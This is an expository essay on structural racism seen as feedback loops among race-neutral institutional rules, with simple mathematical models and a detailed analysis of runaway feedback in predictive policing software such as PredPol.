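# Feedback loops between neutral institutional rules, and whether AI tools that share data reproduce them

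## What structural racism means and when a rule counts as neutral

Structural racism, a contested term in sociology, refers to racial gaps that interacting institutions produce and maintain, whether or not anyone intends them or designs a rule to create them. On this account, a police force, an employer and a bank could each follow a rule that never mentions race, and the combination could still leave one group worse off year after year. In everyday speech, by contrast, racism means hostile beliefs or treatment. The structural idea goes back at least to the 1940s, and most of the research concerns Black and white Americans.

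Suppose an employer rejects applicants who have a criminal record. In this invented example, one resident in ten commits an offence, in every district of the city and every racial group. Police catch half of the offenders in one heavily patrolled district and a quarter elsewhere, so 5 percent of residents in that district have a record, against 2.5 percent in the rest of the city. If 80 percent of the city's Black residents and 20 percent of its white residents live in the patrolled district, 4.5 percent of Black applicants and 3 percent of white applicants have a record. The employer therefore rejects Black applicants for having a record one and a half times as often as white applicants, although both groups offend at the same rate.

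That difference in rejections is a racial gap, meaning a difference in average outcomes between racial groups, whatever its cause. If police in a second city caught half of all offenders in every district, but the offending rate was 10 percent in the first district and 5 percent in the others, the records would be the same as in the first city. Nobody could tell from the employer's files which city was which.

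So far this is a one-way chain of effects, from policing to records to jobs. It becomes a feedback loop, a chain that returns to its start, if some of the people who lose out on jobs turn to crime, the police respond with more patrols, and the patrols produce more records. Poverty in a district might also be a common cause, raising crime and harming people's job prospects separately, with no link between the police and the employer.

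### When a rule counts as neutral

A rule is locally neutral if it ignores race and, judged on its own, makes sense for the institution that applies it. A rule that never mentions race can still fail this test. The sociologist Reskin recounts in *The Race Discrimination System* (2012) that before the late 1960s, Southern states set conditions for registering to vote that included poll taxes, literacy tests and proof that one's grandfather had been a registered voter. None of these conditions mentioned race, but officials used them to keep Black citizens off the rolls. The grandfather requirement was not locally neutral, because an election office has no legitimate reason to ask whether a voter's grandfather was registered.

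Officials also have to apply the rule evenly. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) cites research on mortgage lenders who overlooked a blemish in a white applicant's credit history as untypical but rejected Black and Latino applicants for the same kind of blemish. This is direct discrimination, which means treating people differently because of their group when everything else the decision-maker sees is equal.

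Direct discrimination does not require dislike. The same panel describes an employer who wants to avoid people with criminal records but cannot look the records up. The employer believes that Black applicants are more likely to have a record and judges each Black applicant by that average. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Even if the belief is correct, the employer is treating two people with identical applications differently because of race, which American law forbids in hiring. An employer who has the same worry but checks every applicant's record is following a locally neutral rule.

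Many ordinary practices count as neutral but still perpetuate a gap. For example, many firms hire through their existing staff. If the staff are white and recommend friends and neighbours, the next hires will be mostly white too, even if no manager wants to exclude anyone. In *The Sociology of Discrimination*, Pager and Shepherd (2008) distinguish discrimination, which is behaviour, from prejudice, which is an attitude, stereotypes, which are beliefs, and racism, which is an ideology. Any of these can exist without the others.

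### Disparate impact

Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful because its effect is unequal and unjustified. The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests for certain jobs at a generating plant. Black employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against discrimination at work. The company had not designed the requirements to measure whether anyone could learn a particular job, and white workers without diplomas who had started earlier were doing those jobs well. According to the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men.

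The Court sided with the employees. It held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer whose requirement excludes Black applicants must be able to show that it relates to job performance. This is the business necessity test. *Griggs* is also a small example of one institution passing harm to another. The justices pointed out that the Black employees had gone to inferior, segregated schools, and the diploma rule extended the effect of that schooling to their employment at the plant.

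If the jobs had really needed a diploma, though, the company would probably have won even with the same racial gap. According to the National Research Council, an employer that needs highly educated workers may hire from those who qualify, even if earlier discrimination in schooling means that few of them are Black or Hispanic. Courts often do not hold a practice unlawful if it "merely transmits, rather than expands" discrimination from elsewhere. A lawful rule can therefore still be part of a loop, and finding that every institution obeyed the law does little to establish whether a loop exists.

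Federal enforcement of the doctrine narrowed in 2026. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion that disparate impact properly covers only practices suggesting a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. As Knappenberger reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026), the opinion treats background checks as presumptively job-related. It would also require plaintiffs to prove that the challenged practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or other practices. That would be hard to prove for the record check in the opening example, because the disparity began with the police. In July the Education Department stopped treating unequal effects of school policies as discrimination unless they were intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds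 disparate impact rule* (2026). In the autumn the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had warned employers about blanket exclusions. Agencies cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, and SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026) notes that federal, state and local hiring laws still apply.

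### From cumulative causation to a system

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal described this feedback loop in *An American Dilemma* (1944), a long study of the position of Black Americans, long before lawyers had the concept of disparate impact. He argued that white prejudice kept Black living standards low, and that whites then used those low standards to justify their prejudice. He called this process cumulative causation. It has no primary cause, because "everything is cause to everything else". The process can also improve conditions, because better schooling or income might weaken prejudice, which would allow further gains in both schooling and income.

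Myrdal's circle depends on the attitudes of white people. *Black Power* (1967), by Stokely Carmichael and Charles Hamilton, shifted the focus to institutions and brought the phrase "institutional racism" into wide use. Its best-known contrast comes from Birmingham, Alabama. The book describes white terrorists' bombing of a Black church, which killed children, as individual racism. It attributes the deaths of hundreds of Black babies in the same city each year, for lack of proper food, shelter and medical care, to how the city's institutions work rather than to any one person. Two years later, Harold Baron's essay *The Web of Urban Racism* argued that barriers in big-city housing, schools, jobs and politics supported one another. Large organizations had by then built the old exclusions into their procedures, so an official could produce the same result by following procedure, without making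 a racist choice.

By the 1990s this line of work had plenty of examples, but *Rethinking Racism* (Bonilla-Silva, 1997) argued that it had little theory. Most social scientists still treated racism as ideas people hold and measured it with surveys, which showed it declining while racial gaps persisted. Bonilla-Silva proposed starting from "racialized social systems", societies that distribute economic, political and social rewards partly based on the racial category they assign people. The resulting relations form the society's racial structure. In the United States after the civil rights era, he argued, the practices that maintain this structure have become covert, avoid racial language, are part of institutions' normal operations, and go unnoticed by most whites. That description nearly fits a locally neutral rule, although Bonilla-Silva would dispute that such a rule is innocent.

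Reskin gave the most explicit version of this account. She defines a disparity as any difference in an outcome, and a discrimination system as a set of connected domains, such as housing, schooling, work, credit, health and criminal justice, in which disparities consistently favour the same groups, disparities in one domain reinforce those in others, and discrimination is one source of the disparities. Her central example is residential segregation. Where children attend the nearest school, segregated housing produces segregated schools. Segregation also concentrates Black families in places with worse health care, more predatory lending and harsher policing. A prison term then reduces a person's chances of getting work, credit and housing, and of being able to vote.

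Reskin's third condition for a discrimination system is that discrimination must contribute somewhere in it. Gaps that feed one another are not enough. She uses "discrimination" broadly, to include automatic bias that people are unaware of and unjustified disparate impact. A loop built wholly from locally neutral rules could therefore qualify, provided that at least one of the rules has an unequal effect that its purpose does not justify. If every rule had a good justification, the loop might still run and do the same damage, but it would fall outside her definition.

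Reskin also claims that the system has an emergent property, meaning an outcome that no part can produce alone. Her example is wetness, which water has but hydrogen and oxygen do not. She calls the property that emerges from interlocking racial disparities "über discrimination", a society-wide habit of perceiving and judging people by race. People see Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, more arrests and lower incomes, draw conclusions about who is able or deserving, and carry those conclusions into the next hiring or lending decision. Über discrimination then contributes to disparities within each domain.

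These are two claims, and the second is much harder to check. A researcher can test whether arrests reduce employment and whether lost employment leads to more arrests, and can estimate the size of each effect. It is much less clear how to measure über discrimination separately from the disparities it supposedly produces. The first claim does not depend on the second. Police records could reach employers, and unemployment could lead to more crime, in a city where nobody held any racial beliefs.

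### Whether anyone has to intend it

These writers disagree about the role of intention. Reskin argues that the system operates regardless of what anyone intends, though groups that benefit from it have a stake in its survival. Joe Feagin, a sociologist who has written on systemic racism for decades, puts deliberate exploitation at the centre of his account. He argues that whites took wealth and power unjustly and developed racist ideas to explain and protect what they had. Bonilla-Silva's view falls between these two. He argues that races that receive different rewards develop different collective interests, and that people act on those interests "whether or not the actors are conscious of it". He cites white workers in South Africa who struck in 1922 under the slogan "Workers of the world unite for a White South Africa" and won, among other concessions, a law that kept Black workers out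 of apprenticeships. In his account, an ideology then makes such arrangements look like common sense.

The accounts predict different things, so they disagree about more than blame. If a loop is an accident of uncoordinated rules, then changing one important rule ought to weaken it. If a group with power is defending its position, it should soon replace any rule that is changed. Voter registration in the South followed the second pattern. Reskin reports that when Congress and the courts struck down particular requirements, Black registration did not rise, because officials had other methods ready. She concludes that each requirement was only a superficial cause and that the basic cause was a white minority's hold on power. The example is strong, but the intention in that setting was never much in doubt, so we can learn little from it about an employer who buys background checks because the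 insurer prefers them.

### Criticisms of the concept

Mario Small and Devah Pager, two sociologists sympathetic to the idea of structural racism, concede that their colleagues use the terms for it inconsistently. Reskin writes of a race discrimination system. The National Research Council panel applies "structural discrimination" to processes embedded within organizations. Bonilla-Silva reserves the word "racism" for ideology and calls the rest racial structure. Pierre van den Berghe charged that the broadening of "racism" served a "political agenda". Clair and Denis, in *Sociology of Racism*, reply that most of their colleagues think the broadening necessary, because openly racist attitudes declined and racial inequality did not decline with them. That is a decent argument for having some concept beyond personal prejudice, but it does not show that the various writers are describing one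 phenomenon. Anyone who meets the phrase "structural racism" in an argument therefore has to ask which institutions and which links the speaker means.

Psychologist Lee Jussim points to an apparent conflict between studies that find large racial disparities and studies that find few discriminatory acts. He argues that researchers who explain the disparities by "systemic racism" must identify the particular racist system independently of the unequal outcome, then show that it causes that outcome. Otherwise the gap is treated as proof of its own cause, a problem that Free Black Thought's *Inequality Has Become Its Own Explanation* describes in its title. Bonilla-Silva made nearly the same complaint about the older view, which explained behaviour by racist beliefs and then used that behaviour as proof of the beliefs.

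Reskin is open to this criticism because she proposes that researchers assume discrimination plays a part in every observed racial disparity until somebody demonstrates otherwise. That is a defensible way to decide where to look, but as a rule of evidence it lets a failure to find the cause count in favour of the theory. She also admits that sociologists cannot yet solve the simultaneous equations that a system with feedback requires, a task Myrdal had already placed "far behind the horizon" in 1944. The National Research Council observed in 2004 that social scientists had done little to find out whether discrimination accumulates across domains or generations. Reskin had suggested a way forward, to which Jussim would have little reason to object, in her 2002 presidential address to the American Sociological Association, *Including Mechanisms in Our Models of Ascriptive Inequality*. She argued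 that nobody can test a theory about motives, so researchers should study the mechanisms that turn race into unequal outcomes.

Defenders do have a good answer to one common test for discrimination, which compares people of different races while holding other characteristics equal and measures the gap that remains. In the opening example, comparing only applicants with the same criminal record makes the gap at the employer disappear. That result is correct about the employer but doesn't explain how the records came to differ. Pager and Shepherd raise the same problem with studies of lending, which normally hold credit history constant even though it may itself be partly a product of earlier discrimination. They also warn of the opposite error. Researchers rarely observe everything that matters to a decision, such as an applicant's reliability, so a remaining gap may have a cause they did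 not measure. The gap can therefore understate or overstate discrimination, and usually nobody knows which.

Other critics offer explanations that compete with the structural one. In *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018), the economist Thomas Sowell argues that success in most fields depends on several conditions holding at once, so small differences between groups can produce very unequal results even without discrimination. He points out that achievement varies by birth order even among children of the same parents, and sees no reason to expect equal outcomes between groups that differ in average age, region and family life. Others, from Daniel Patrick Moynihan in the 1960s to Orlando Patterson, gave more weight to family structure or culture, often while tracing these back to slavery and segregation. The sociologist Andreas Wimmer objects that American scholars tend to assume race is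 the main cause before separating it from class and other processes.

Some of these rival explanations are compatible with a feedback loop. Glenn Loury, another economist, has urged more attention to how people acquire skills and less to bias, yet his work contains one of the clearest examples of a loop. In the National Research Council's retelling, admissions officers at top colleges believe that members of some group are less likely to succeed, and admit few of them. Young people in the group then see less point in preparing, so fewer become well qualified, and the officers' belief turns out to be true. Someone who sees only the result will correctly notice a difference in effort, but may attribute it to culture and miss how the admissions decisions maintain it. Evidence is needed to tell whether a given cultural or family pattern arose this way, and Sowell's point holds wherever nobody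 can show that the institution shaped the behaviour.

Bonilla-Silva accepts that analysts should compare Black and white people in the same class position, but also asks why Black people are so much more likely to be in the lower positions to begin with. If a racial gap in loan approvals disappears among applicants whose parents had the same income, the lender is not adding to the gap, and researchers have to explain why the parents' incomes differed.

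## Mapping the links and telling a loop from a chain

Anyone who claims that several institutions form a feedback loop should be able to draw it. The diagram shows each institution, the rule it applies, the record that rule creates, and who reads that record next. Any path of arrows that returns to its start is a loop. The table applies this method to an invented city where no rule mentions race.

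| Institution | Rule | What the rule produces | Who responds to it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Patrol more where there is more recorded crime | Arrest records | Employers |
| Employer | Reject applicants who have a record | Lost wages and missed payments | Credit bureau |
| Credit bureau | Lower the score after missed payments | A low credit score | Landlords |
| Landlord | Reject tenants with low scores | A move to a cheaper district | Police, if they patrol that district heavily |

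The path leads back to the police even though the landlord sends them no data, because the rejected tenant rents in a cheaper district where officers make more stops. Someone who traced only the files would mistake this loop for a chain, so the map has to show where people go as well as where records go.

Each arrow needs its own evidence, since an employer, for example, may have access to arrest records and never look at them. Each arrow also needs a sign, which is plus if a larger gap at its start produces a larger gap at its end, and minus if it produces a smaller one. If extra patrols deter crime, for example, the arrow from patrols to crime is a minus. A loop with an even number of minus signs, including zero, reinforces the original change. A loop with an odd number counteracts the change and is called a balancing loop.

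The map should also list what it omits. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2020) includes such a list for its model of racial gaps in medical diagnosis. The model calculates trust in health care, takes insurance coverage as given, and leaves out the quality of treatment. This matters because loops are easy to draw. MITRE's *A Systems Analysis of the Black-White Racial Wealth Gap*, a map of Washington, D.C., has so many arrows connecting homeownership, medical debt, transit costs and many other factors that some are almost bound to form a loop.

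### Evidence for a loop, a chain or a common cause

Suppose Black residents of a city have more police records and worse credit than white residents. Police records may damage credit in a one-way chain, the two gaps may widen each other in a loop, or a common cause such as a factory closure may have produced both. The correlation could look the same in all three cases.

To separate these explanations, a researcher needs an event that directly changes only one gap. In a chain, a change in police records affects credit, but a change in credit does not affect police records. In a loop, each affects the other. If a common cause is responsible for both gaps, changing one does not affect the other.

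The order of events is weaker evidence. After a factory closes, workers might miss loan payments within a month, but thefts might not rise for a year. Credit trouble would then seem to cause crime even if the closure caused both.

Mistaking one structure for another leads to practical errors. If a chain runs from policing to credit, a reformer who believes it is a loop will wrongly expect easier credit to reduce arrests. A reformer who mistakes a loop for a chain will leave the lender's rules unchanged, because policing seems to affect lending but not the reverse, and the gap will last longer than expected. If the factory closure caused both gaps, forbidding lenders to look at police records will close neither. The opposite error is to blame the closure for everything and leave in place the rules that prolong its effects.

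In *No Credit For Time Served?*, Aneja and Avenancio-León (2021) tested each direction of a possible loop between jail and credit. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, a clerk assigns criminal cases to courts at random, and some judges jail more defendants than others. Whether similar defendants go to jail therefore depends partly on chance, so the researchers could compare their credit afterwards. To test whether credit affects reoffending, they used the cut-off scores that lenders use to set credit limits. Two nearly identical borrowers whose scores fall just on either side of a cut-off may get different amounts of credit. The researchers found that jail reduced access to credit and that, among former inmates, less credit led to more reoffending.

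The estimated drop in credit scores after jail was 12 points in an ordinary statistical comparison, but 42 to 57 points in the comparison based on randomly assigned judges. Hidden differences between people can conceal a link as well as create a false one.

However, the evidence for the two halves of this loop does not quite cover the same people. The average credit score in the sample was 575, but the test of the return link used only people with scores above 600. The study also follows individuals, and a loop that traps individuals produces a racial gap only if one group enters it more often or finds it harder to leave. Black people made up 38 percent of the sample and about 19 percent of the county's population, so unequal entry is plausible, but the study did not estimate how much of any racial gap the loop explains.

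Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that the causal graphs researchers commonly use cannot show a feedback loop because they cannot contain circles. One solution is to give every variable a date. For example, police records in 2024 affect credit in 2025, which affects police records in 2026. The loop then becomes a chain in which police records appear twice, and a researcher with only one year of data cannot see it.

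### A model with two institutions

A small model shows how much difference a loop can make. Let p be the gap in police records and c the gap in credit, both in points on a common scale. In each round, 70 percent of each gap carries over, and each gap adds 20 percent of its size to the other:

new p = 0.7p + 0.2c

new c = 0.7c + 0.2p

The invented coefficients are the same for everyone, so neither institution treats the groups differently. The calculation starts with p = 10 and c = 0. The initial gap might be left over from a discriminatory rule that has ended. Stiens's *Structural Racism and System Dynamics* gives the example of federally backed mortgages in the 1940s and 1950s, which went overwhelmingly to white buyers. Their families' gains in home equity helped pay for houses near better schools long after the rule had ended.

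The table shows p and then c after each round. In the chain, policing affects credit but credit no longer affects policing. The strong loop has links of 0.35 instead of 0.2.

| Round | Loop, links of 0.2 | Chain, one link of 0.2 | Strong loop, links of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| 1 | 7.00 and 2.00 | 7.00 and 2.00 | 7.00 and 3.50 |
| 2 | 5.30 and 2.80 | 4.90 and 2.80 | 6.13 and 4.90 |
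| 3 | 4.27 and 3.02 | 3.43 and 2.94 | 6.00 and 5.57 |
| 10 | 1.75 and 1.74 | 0.28 and 0.81 | 8.14 and 8.14 |

With no links, the police gap would be 0.28 after ten rounds. With the loop, it is 1.75, about six times as large but still less than a fifth of its starting value. Removing the effect of credit on policing lowers the police gap to 0.28 again. The credit gap is then 0.81, because part of the police gap is still added to it every round.

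The credit figures for the chain and the ordinary loop are identical for two rounds and nearly identical in the third, so a researcher could not tell from a few years of credit data which one was operating.

The long-run rate of change takes only a little algebra. Call the effect of credit on policing a, and the effect of policing on credit b. After enough rounds, both gaps change by the same factor each time. Call that factor r, so that:

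rp = 0.7p + ac

rc = 0.7c + bp

Subtracting the 0.7 terms gives (r − 0.7)p = ac and (r − 0.7)c = bp. Multiplying these two equations and cancelling p and c leaves (r − 0.7)² = ab, so:

r = 0.7 + √(ab)

With both links at 0.2, r is 0.9. The gaps eventually shrink by 10 percent a round and take between six and seven rounds to halve, compared with about two without links. With both links at 0.35, r is 1.05 and the gaps eventually grow by 5 percent a round. Even then, the police gap falls for the first three rounds and does not pass 10 again until round 15, so an early decline does not rule out a growing loop.

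The gaps grow only if r is above 1, which here requires ab to be greater than 0.09. That threshold is 0.3, the share of the police gap that fades each round, multiplied by the same share for the credit gap. Because the formula multiplies the links, even a very strong link in one direction has no long-run effect if the other is zero. Most loops of this kind are too weak to enlarge a gap and only make it fade more slowly.

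### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, weak loops eventually fade to nothing, but many American racial gaps have lasted for generations. Stiens shows that Black household income stayed an almost constant share of white household income for half a century. A loop alone would produce a constant gap only if r were exactly 1, which would be unlikely. Something probably keeps adding to the gap.

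Suppose an outside source adds one point to the police gap every round. With no links, the police gap settles at 3.3. With both links at 0.2, it settles at 6 and the credit gap at 4. The loop enlarges the effect of a continuing cause, and removing the gaps once would help only briefly.

CORE Econ's *Persistent racial inequality in the United States*, part of an economics teaching project, has a model of this kind. It ranks families by income from 1 to 100. A white child's expected rank as an adult is 35 plus 0.3 times the parents' rank, and a Black child's is 25 plus 0.25 times the parents' rank. Over generations, white families settle at rank 50 and Black families at 33.3. If a Black family rises to 50, the next generation's expected rank is 37.5 and the one after that is 34.4. The gap persists mainly because the model starts Black children at 25 and white children at 35, a difference that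 CORE Econ attributes to continuing discrimination, segregation and political inequality. CORE Econ also calls these forces positive feedback, which it defines as a process that magnifies an initial change, but initial changes fade in its equations.

*The Dynamics of the Racial Wealth Gap* (Aliprantis, Carroll and Young, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed economic model matched to American data on wealth and earnings. In that model, one-time wealth transfers reduce the gap only temporarily unless Black and white earnings also become equal.

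Using the same coefficients for everyone is another simplification. *Don't bury the lede* describes workshops where participants mapped the effects of American drug policy. The loops differed so much by race and class that the organizers drew separate diagrams. If police records damage one group's credit more than another's, a gap can open even between groups that start out equal.

*Systems approaches for uncovering mechanisms of structural racism impacting childrens environmental health* (Payne-Sturges, Ballard and Dilworth-Bart, 2024) lists other features that a linear model lacks, including delays, effects out of proportion to their causes, and path dependence, where early events determine which of several outcomes a system reaches. Growth of 5 percent a round also cannot continue forever, because no more than 100 percent of a group can have a police record.

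System dynamics, a method of simulating how quantities build up and affect one another over time, can include all of these. Stiens uses its diagrams to show two opposing effects of prison. Prison may deter crime and so reduce later imprisonment, but it also damages job prospects, which may push people back into crime. The diagram cannot show which effect is larger, and many of the effects appear only years later, when prisoners come home.

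Stiens also infers that strong balancing loops protect racial inequality, because many gaps narrowed during the antipoverty programmes of the late 1960s and early 1970s and then widened again or stopped narrowing. That pattern is not enough to show that such loops exist. In the version of the two-institution model with an outside source, the gaps also return after a temporary improvement, although the links between the institutions only reinforce each other. They return because the source keeps adding to them. The only balancing process is the ordinary fading of each gap, and the gaps stop growing when this fading cancels what the source and the links add.

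Kuhlberg and colleagues went on to build a full simulation. In their model, successful treatment builds trust in medicine, and trust brings more people in for screening. Missed diagnoses lead to deaths, which reduce trust. Because Black and white Americans start with very different experiences of medical care, a more accurate diagnostic algorithm has only limited benefit for some groups. The model assumes that people take twice as long to forget a death as a good outcome, based on participants' discussions of their own experience. The researchers also acknowledge that the data they might use to check the model come from the same biased institutions. The simulation is best read as a precise hypothesis. *System Dynamics and Structural Racism*, a review of the field, found only nine articles, most of them qualitative, so there are few other simulations to compare it with.

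### Loops around a decision-making algorithm

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, apply the distinction between chains and loops, which they call series and feedback connections, to machine learning, in which software learns from past cases to make predictions. They classify loops by the part of the decision-making process that a decision changes, and a bank's lending decisions can create all five types:

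- **Sampling loop:** people from a group that the bank often rejects stop applying.
- **Individual loop:** the decision changes an applicant's real ability to repay.
- **Feature loop:** the decision changes the applicant's credit score, which the bank reads next time.
- **Outcome loop:** the bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.
- **Machine-learning model loop:** the bank learns only whether approved borrowers repay, and retrains its software on those cases.

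The outcome loop closes only if the bank uses the repayment result again, for instance in retraining. Retraining alone does not create a model loop. If the bank could add every applicant's result to its data, whatever it had decided, the data would not depend on its decisions.

A loop can also reduce an error. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In one run, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The group with less interest in the video shrank from 504 users to 89. In another run, however, the software at first underestimated one group's interest, then gradually corrected the mistake using data from its own recommendations.

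A linear system can be stable even when it has positive (reinforcing) feedback. The two-institution model is linear and its links reinforce each other, yet both gaps fade when the links are 0.2. This contradicts Pagan and colleagues' claim that positive feedback always makes a linear system unstable. Their suggestion to ask where a system settles, and whether that result is desirable, is more useful than the label "positive feedback".

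Their classification covers one decision-maker at a time, which limits its use for loops between institutions. Suppose a bank's loan refusals push some people into crime, and they lose their jobs after being arrested. The bank would see only that these applicants had become less able to repay, and the police would not appear in its diagram.

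## Testing for a loop in police deployment

The police force in the invented city patrols more where there is more recorded crime. Many real forces do the same. Some use pin maps, and others use place-based predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen. The rule is locally neutral, but it can form a loop even without a second institution, because patrols add to the crime records that the force uses to plan later patrols.

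For that loop to run, new records must change the forecasts, the forecasts must change where officers go, and the officers' presence must change what enters the records. The last link depends on the type of crime. Police discover some incidents by being present, and residents report others. If a street-corner drug sale is recorded at all, police usually discovered it, whereas a burglary victim usually calls the police wherever the patrols are.

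### How PredPol chooses places

The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of work by the Los Angeles Police Department and researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Its software divides a city into squares 500 feet on each side and ranks them before every shift, using only the type, time and place of past crimes. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) describes a large American jurisdiction where officers received a map of the 24 highest-ranked squares in their district and visited them between calls. The company recommended spending about six minutes an hour in each square.

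The ranking comes from a formula for earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give it as follows for square r at time t:

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ is the expected number of incidents per day in a square, and μ is the square's steady background rate. The sum runs over past incidents in that square, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each incident sets off an average of θ further incidents, and ω determines how fast that effect fades. Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. A burglary then raises the expected rate in its square by 0.03 incidents a day at first and by about half that a week later. Over time, the increases add up to 0.3 incidents.

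This reflects a real pattern, since a burglar who succeeds on one street may well return to it. But the formula counts records of crime, which can increase because crime rose or because somebody was there to notice it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an objection to the analogy with earthquakes: seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens. Police have no such instrument for crime. If a patrol officer records one more offence in a square, the square's forecast rises just as it would if crime had increased.

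### Drug offences in Oakland

Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) made this worry famous. To find out whether police records misrepresent drug crime in Oakland, California, the researchers estimated drug use without police data. They built a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics, and gave it rates of drug use from a 2011 federal health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and mostly followed population density. The police records, however, were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas that had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them. According to HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the records also included drug incidents that led to no arrest.

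Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on these records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each part of the city. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at one and a half times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

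That result does not require a loop, because the records already contained a racial gap and the forecasts reproduced it. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac ran another simulation in which recorded crime rose by 20 percent in every targeted square and the extra records entered the next day's forecast. The gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and those for the rest of the city then kept growing. The 20 percent was an assumption, so the simulation shows what happens if patrols add to the records, but not how much they add in practice.

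The estimate of drug use is also uncertain because it applies national survey rates to one city. Lum and Isaac reply that people have much more reason to hide drug use from the police than from a health survey. Their reply is reasonable, and the estimate could be quite wrong without accounting for a difference of 200 to 1.

### An urn model of two districts

Ensign and colleagues wanted to know where such a loop ends up. They reduced the problem to one officer, two districts and an urn, a standard device in probability theory:

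1. The urn holds red and black balls. Each red ball is a past record from district A, and each black ball is one from district B.
2. Every day somebody draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. The officer goes to the district of that colour.
3. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the district's crime rate. If that happens, one more ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

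The share of red balls is therefore also the share of days the officer goes to A. The model assumes, in the police's favor, that an officer who visits a district finds crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues judge the outcome by whether each district's share of patrols eventually matches its share of crime.

Suppose both districts have the same crime rate, so each should get half the patrols. A's share eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the number of balls of each colour at the start, so more data never corrects the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, A usually ends up with between 50 and 70 percent of patrols. With 600 and 400, A's share is usually within about three percentage points of 60 percent.

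The case where districts have equal crime rates matters most for structural racism. If earlier discrimination left too many records in a Black district, an officer who follows the urn will keep going there too often, even if the officer is unbiased. On average, the excess neither grows nor shrinks. In the two-institution model, a gap stayed constant only if the growth factor r was exactly 1. The urn meets that condition automatically when crime rates are equal.

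Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. If patrols start evenly split, A produces 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 new records a day and B produces 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055. B supplies 52.4 percent of the new records but only 50 percent of the old ones, so its share of the urn rises. Once B has 60 percent of patrols, it supplies 62.3 percent of new records, and its share rises again. It can settle only at 100 percent. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to B, although it has only slightly more than half of the crime.

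The proof does not show how long this takes. In the simple urn, ignoring chance, an officer who starts with 50 records from each district would need roughly 180 years of daily patrols to reach a 60–40 split, because each new record is a smaller share of the total. Discarding old records speeds the process up. PredPol bases its forecasts on a limited period, so recent patrols account for more of its data. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by letting each ball disappear with a probability of 1 percent a day.

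They ran that version with Lum and Isaac's data on three parts of Oakland. The two areas with the most recorded drug crime, Top1 and Top2, started with 609 and 379 balls, and a randomly chosen area started with 7. The survey-based estimates of drug incidents were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 a day. In proportion to these estimates, Top1 should get 56.7 percent of patrols when paired with Top2 and 61.0 percent when paired with the random area. Over 1,000 simulated days, Top1's share moved towards 100 percent in both comparisons.

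When the rates differ, all patrols eventually go to the district that yields more discoveries per visit, even if it began with fewer records. That district might have more crime, or its crime might just be easier to see. If residents of two districts use drugs equally often, but on the street in one and behind closed doors in the other, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the first, as if it had more crime.

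### When residents also report crime

Real forecasts draw on reported incidents too, and these arrive from both districts wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues therefore give discovered and reported incidents separate weights that add up to 1. Let w be the weight on reports and x the share of patrols that goes to A. If residents also report crime at the true rates of 10 and 11 percent, the expected additions to the urn each day are:

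A: 0.10 × [(1 − w)x + w]

B: 0.11 × [(1 − w)(1 − x) + w]

The patrols settle where A's share of these additions equals x, its share of the urn. With w at one half, this condition simplifies to x² − 22x + 10 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 11 − √111, or 46.4 percent. The correct figure is 10/21, or 47.6 percent. The same calculation with other weights gives:

| Weight on reported incidents | Share of patrols that district A receives |
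|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 25% | 44.1% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| All | 47.6% (correct) |

Even a small weight on residents' reports stops the runaway feedback, because reports keep arriving from district A however rarely the officer visits. A fixed error remains, which is about one percentage point at equal weights. The error grows when the districts differ more. With crime rates of 5 and 10 percent and equal weights, the lower-crime district gets 26.8 percent of patrols instead of the correct 33.3 percent. With the Oakland rates, Top1 gets about 60 percent of patrols when paired with Top2, instead of 56.7 percent, and about 66 percent when paired with the random area, instead of 61.0 percent.

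As Ensign and colleagues stress, reports cannot remove the error entirely, but for most purposes its size matters more. In the urn model, the error is modest if a force gets half its data from residents and severe if it relies on what its own officers find. PredPol's actual formula did worse than the urn. When Ensign and colleagues simulated it for a year at a time, the forecasts seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

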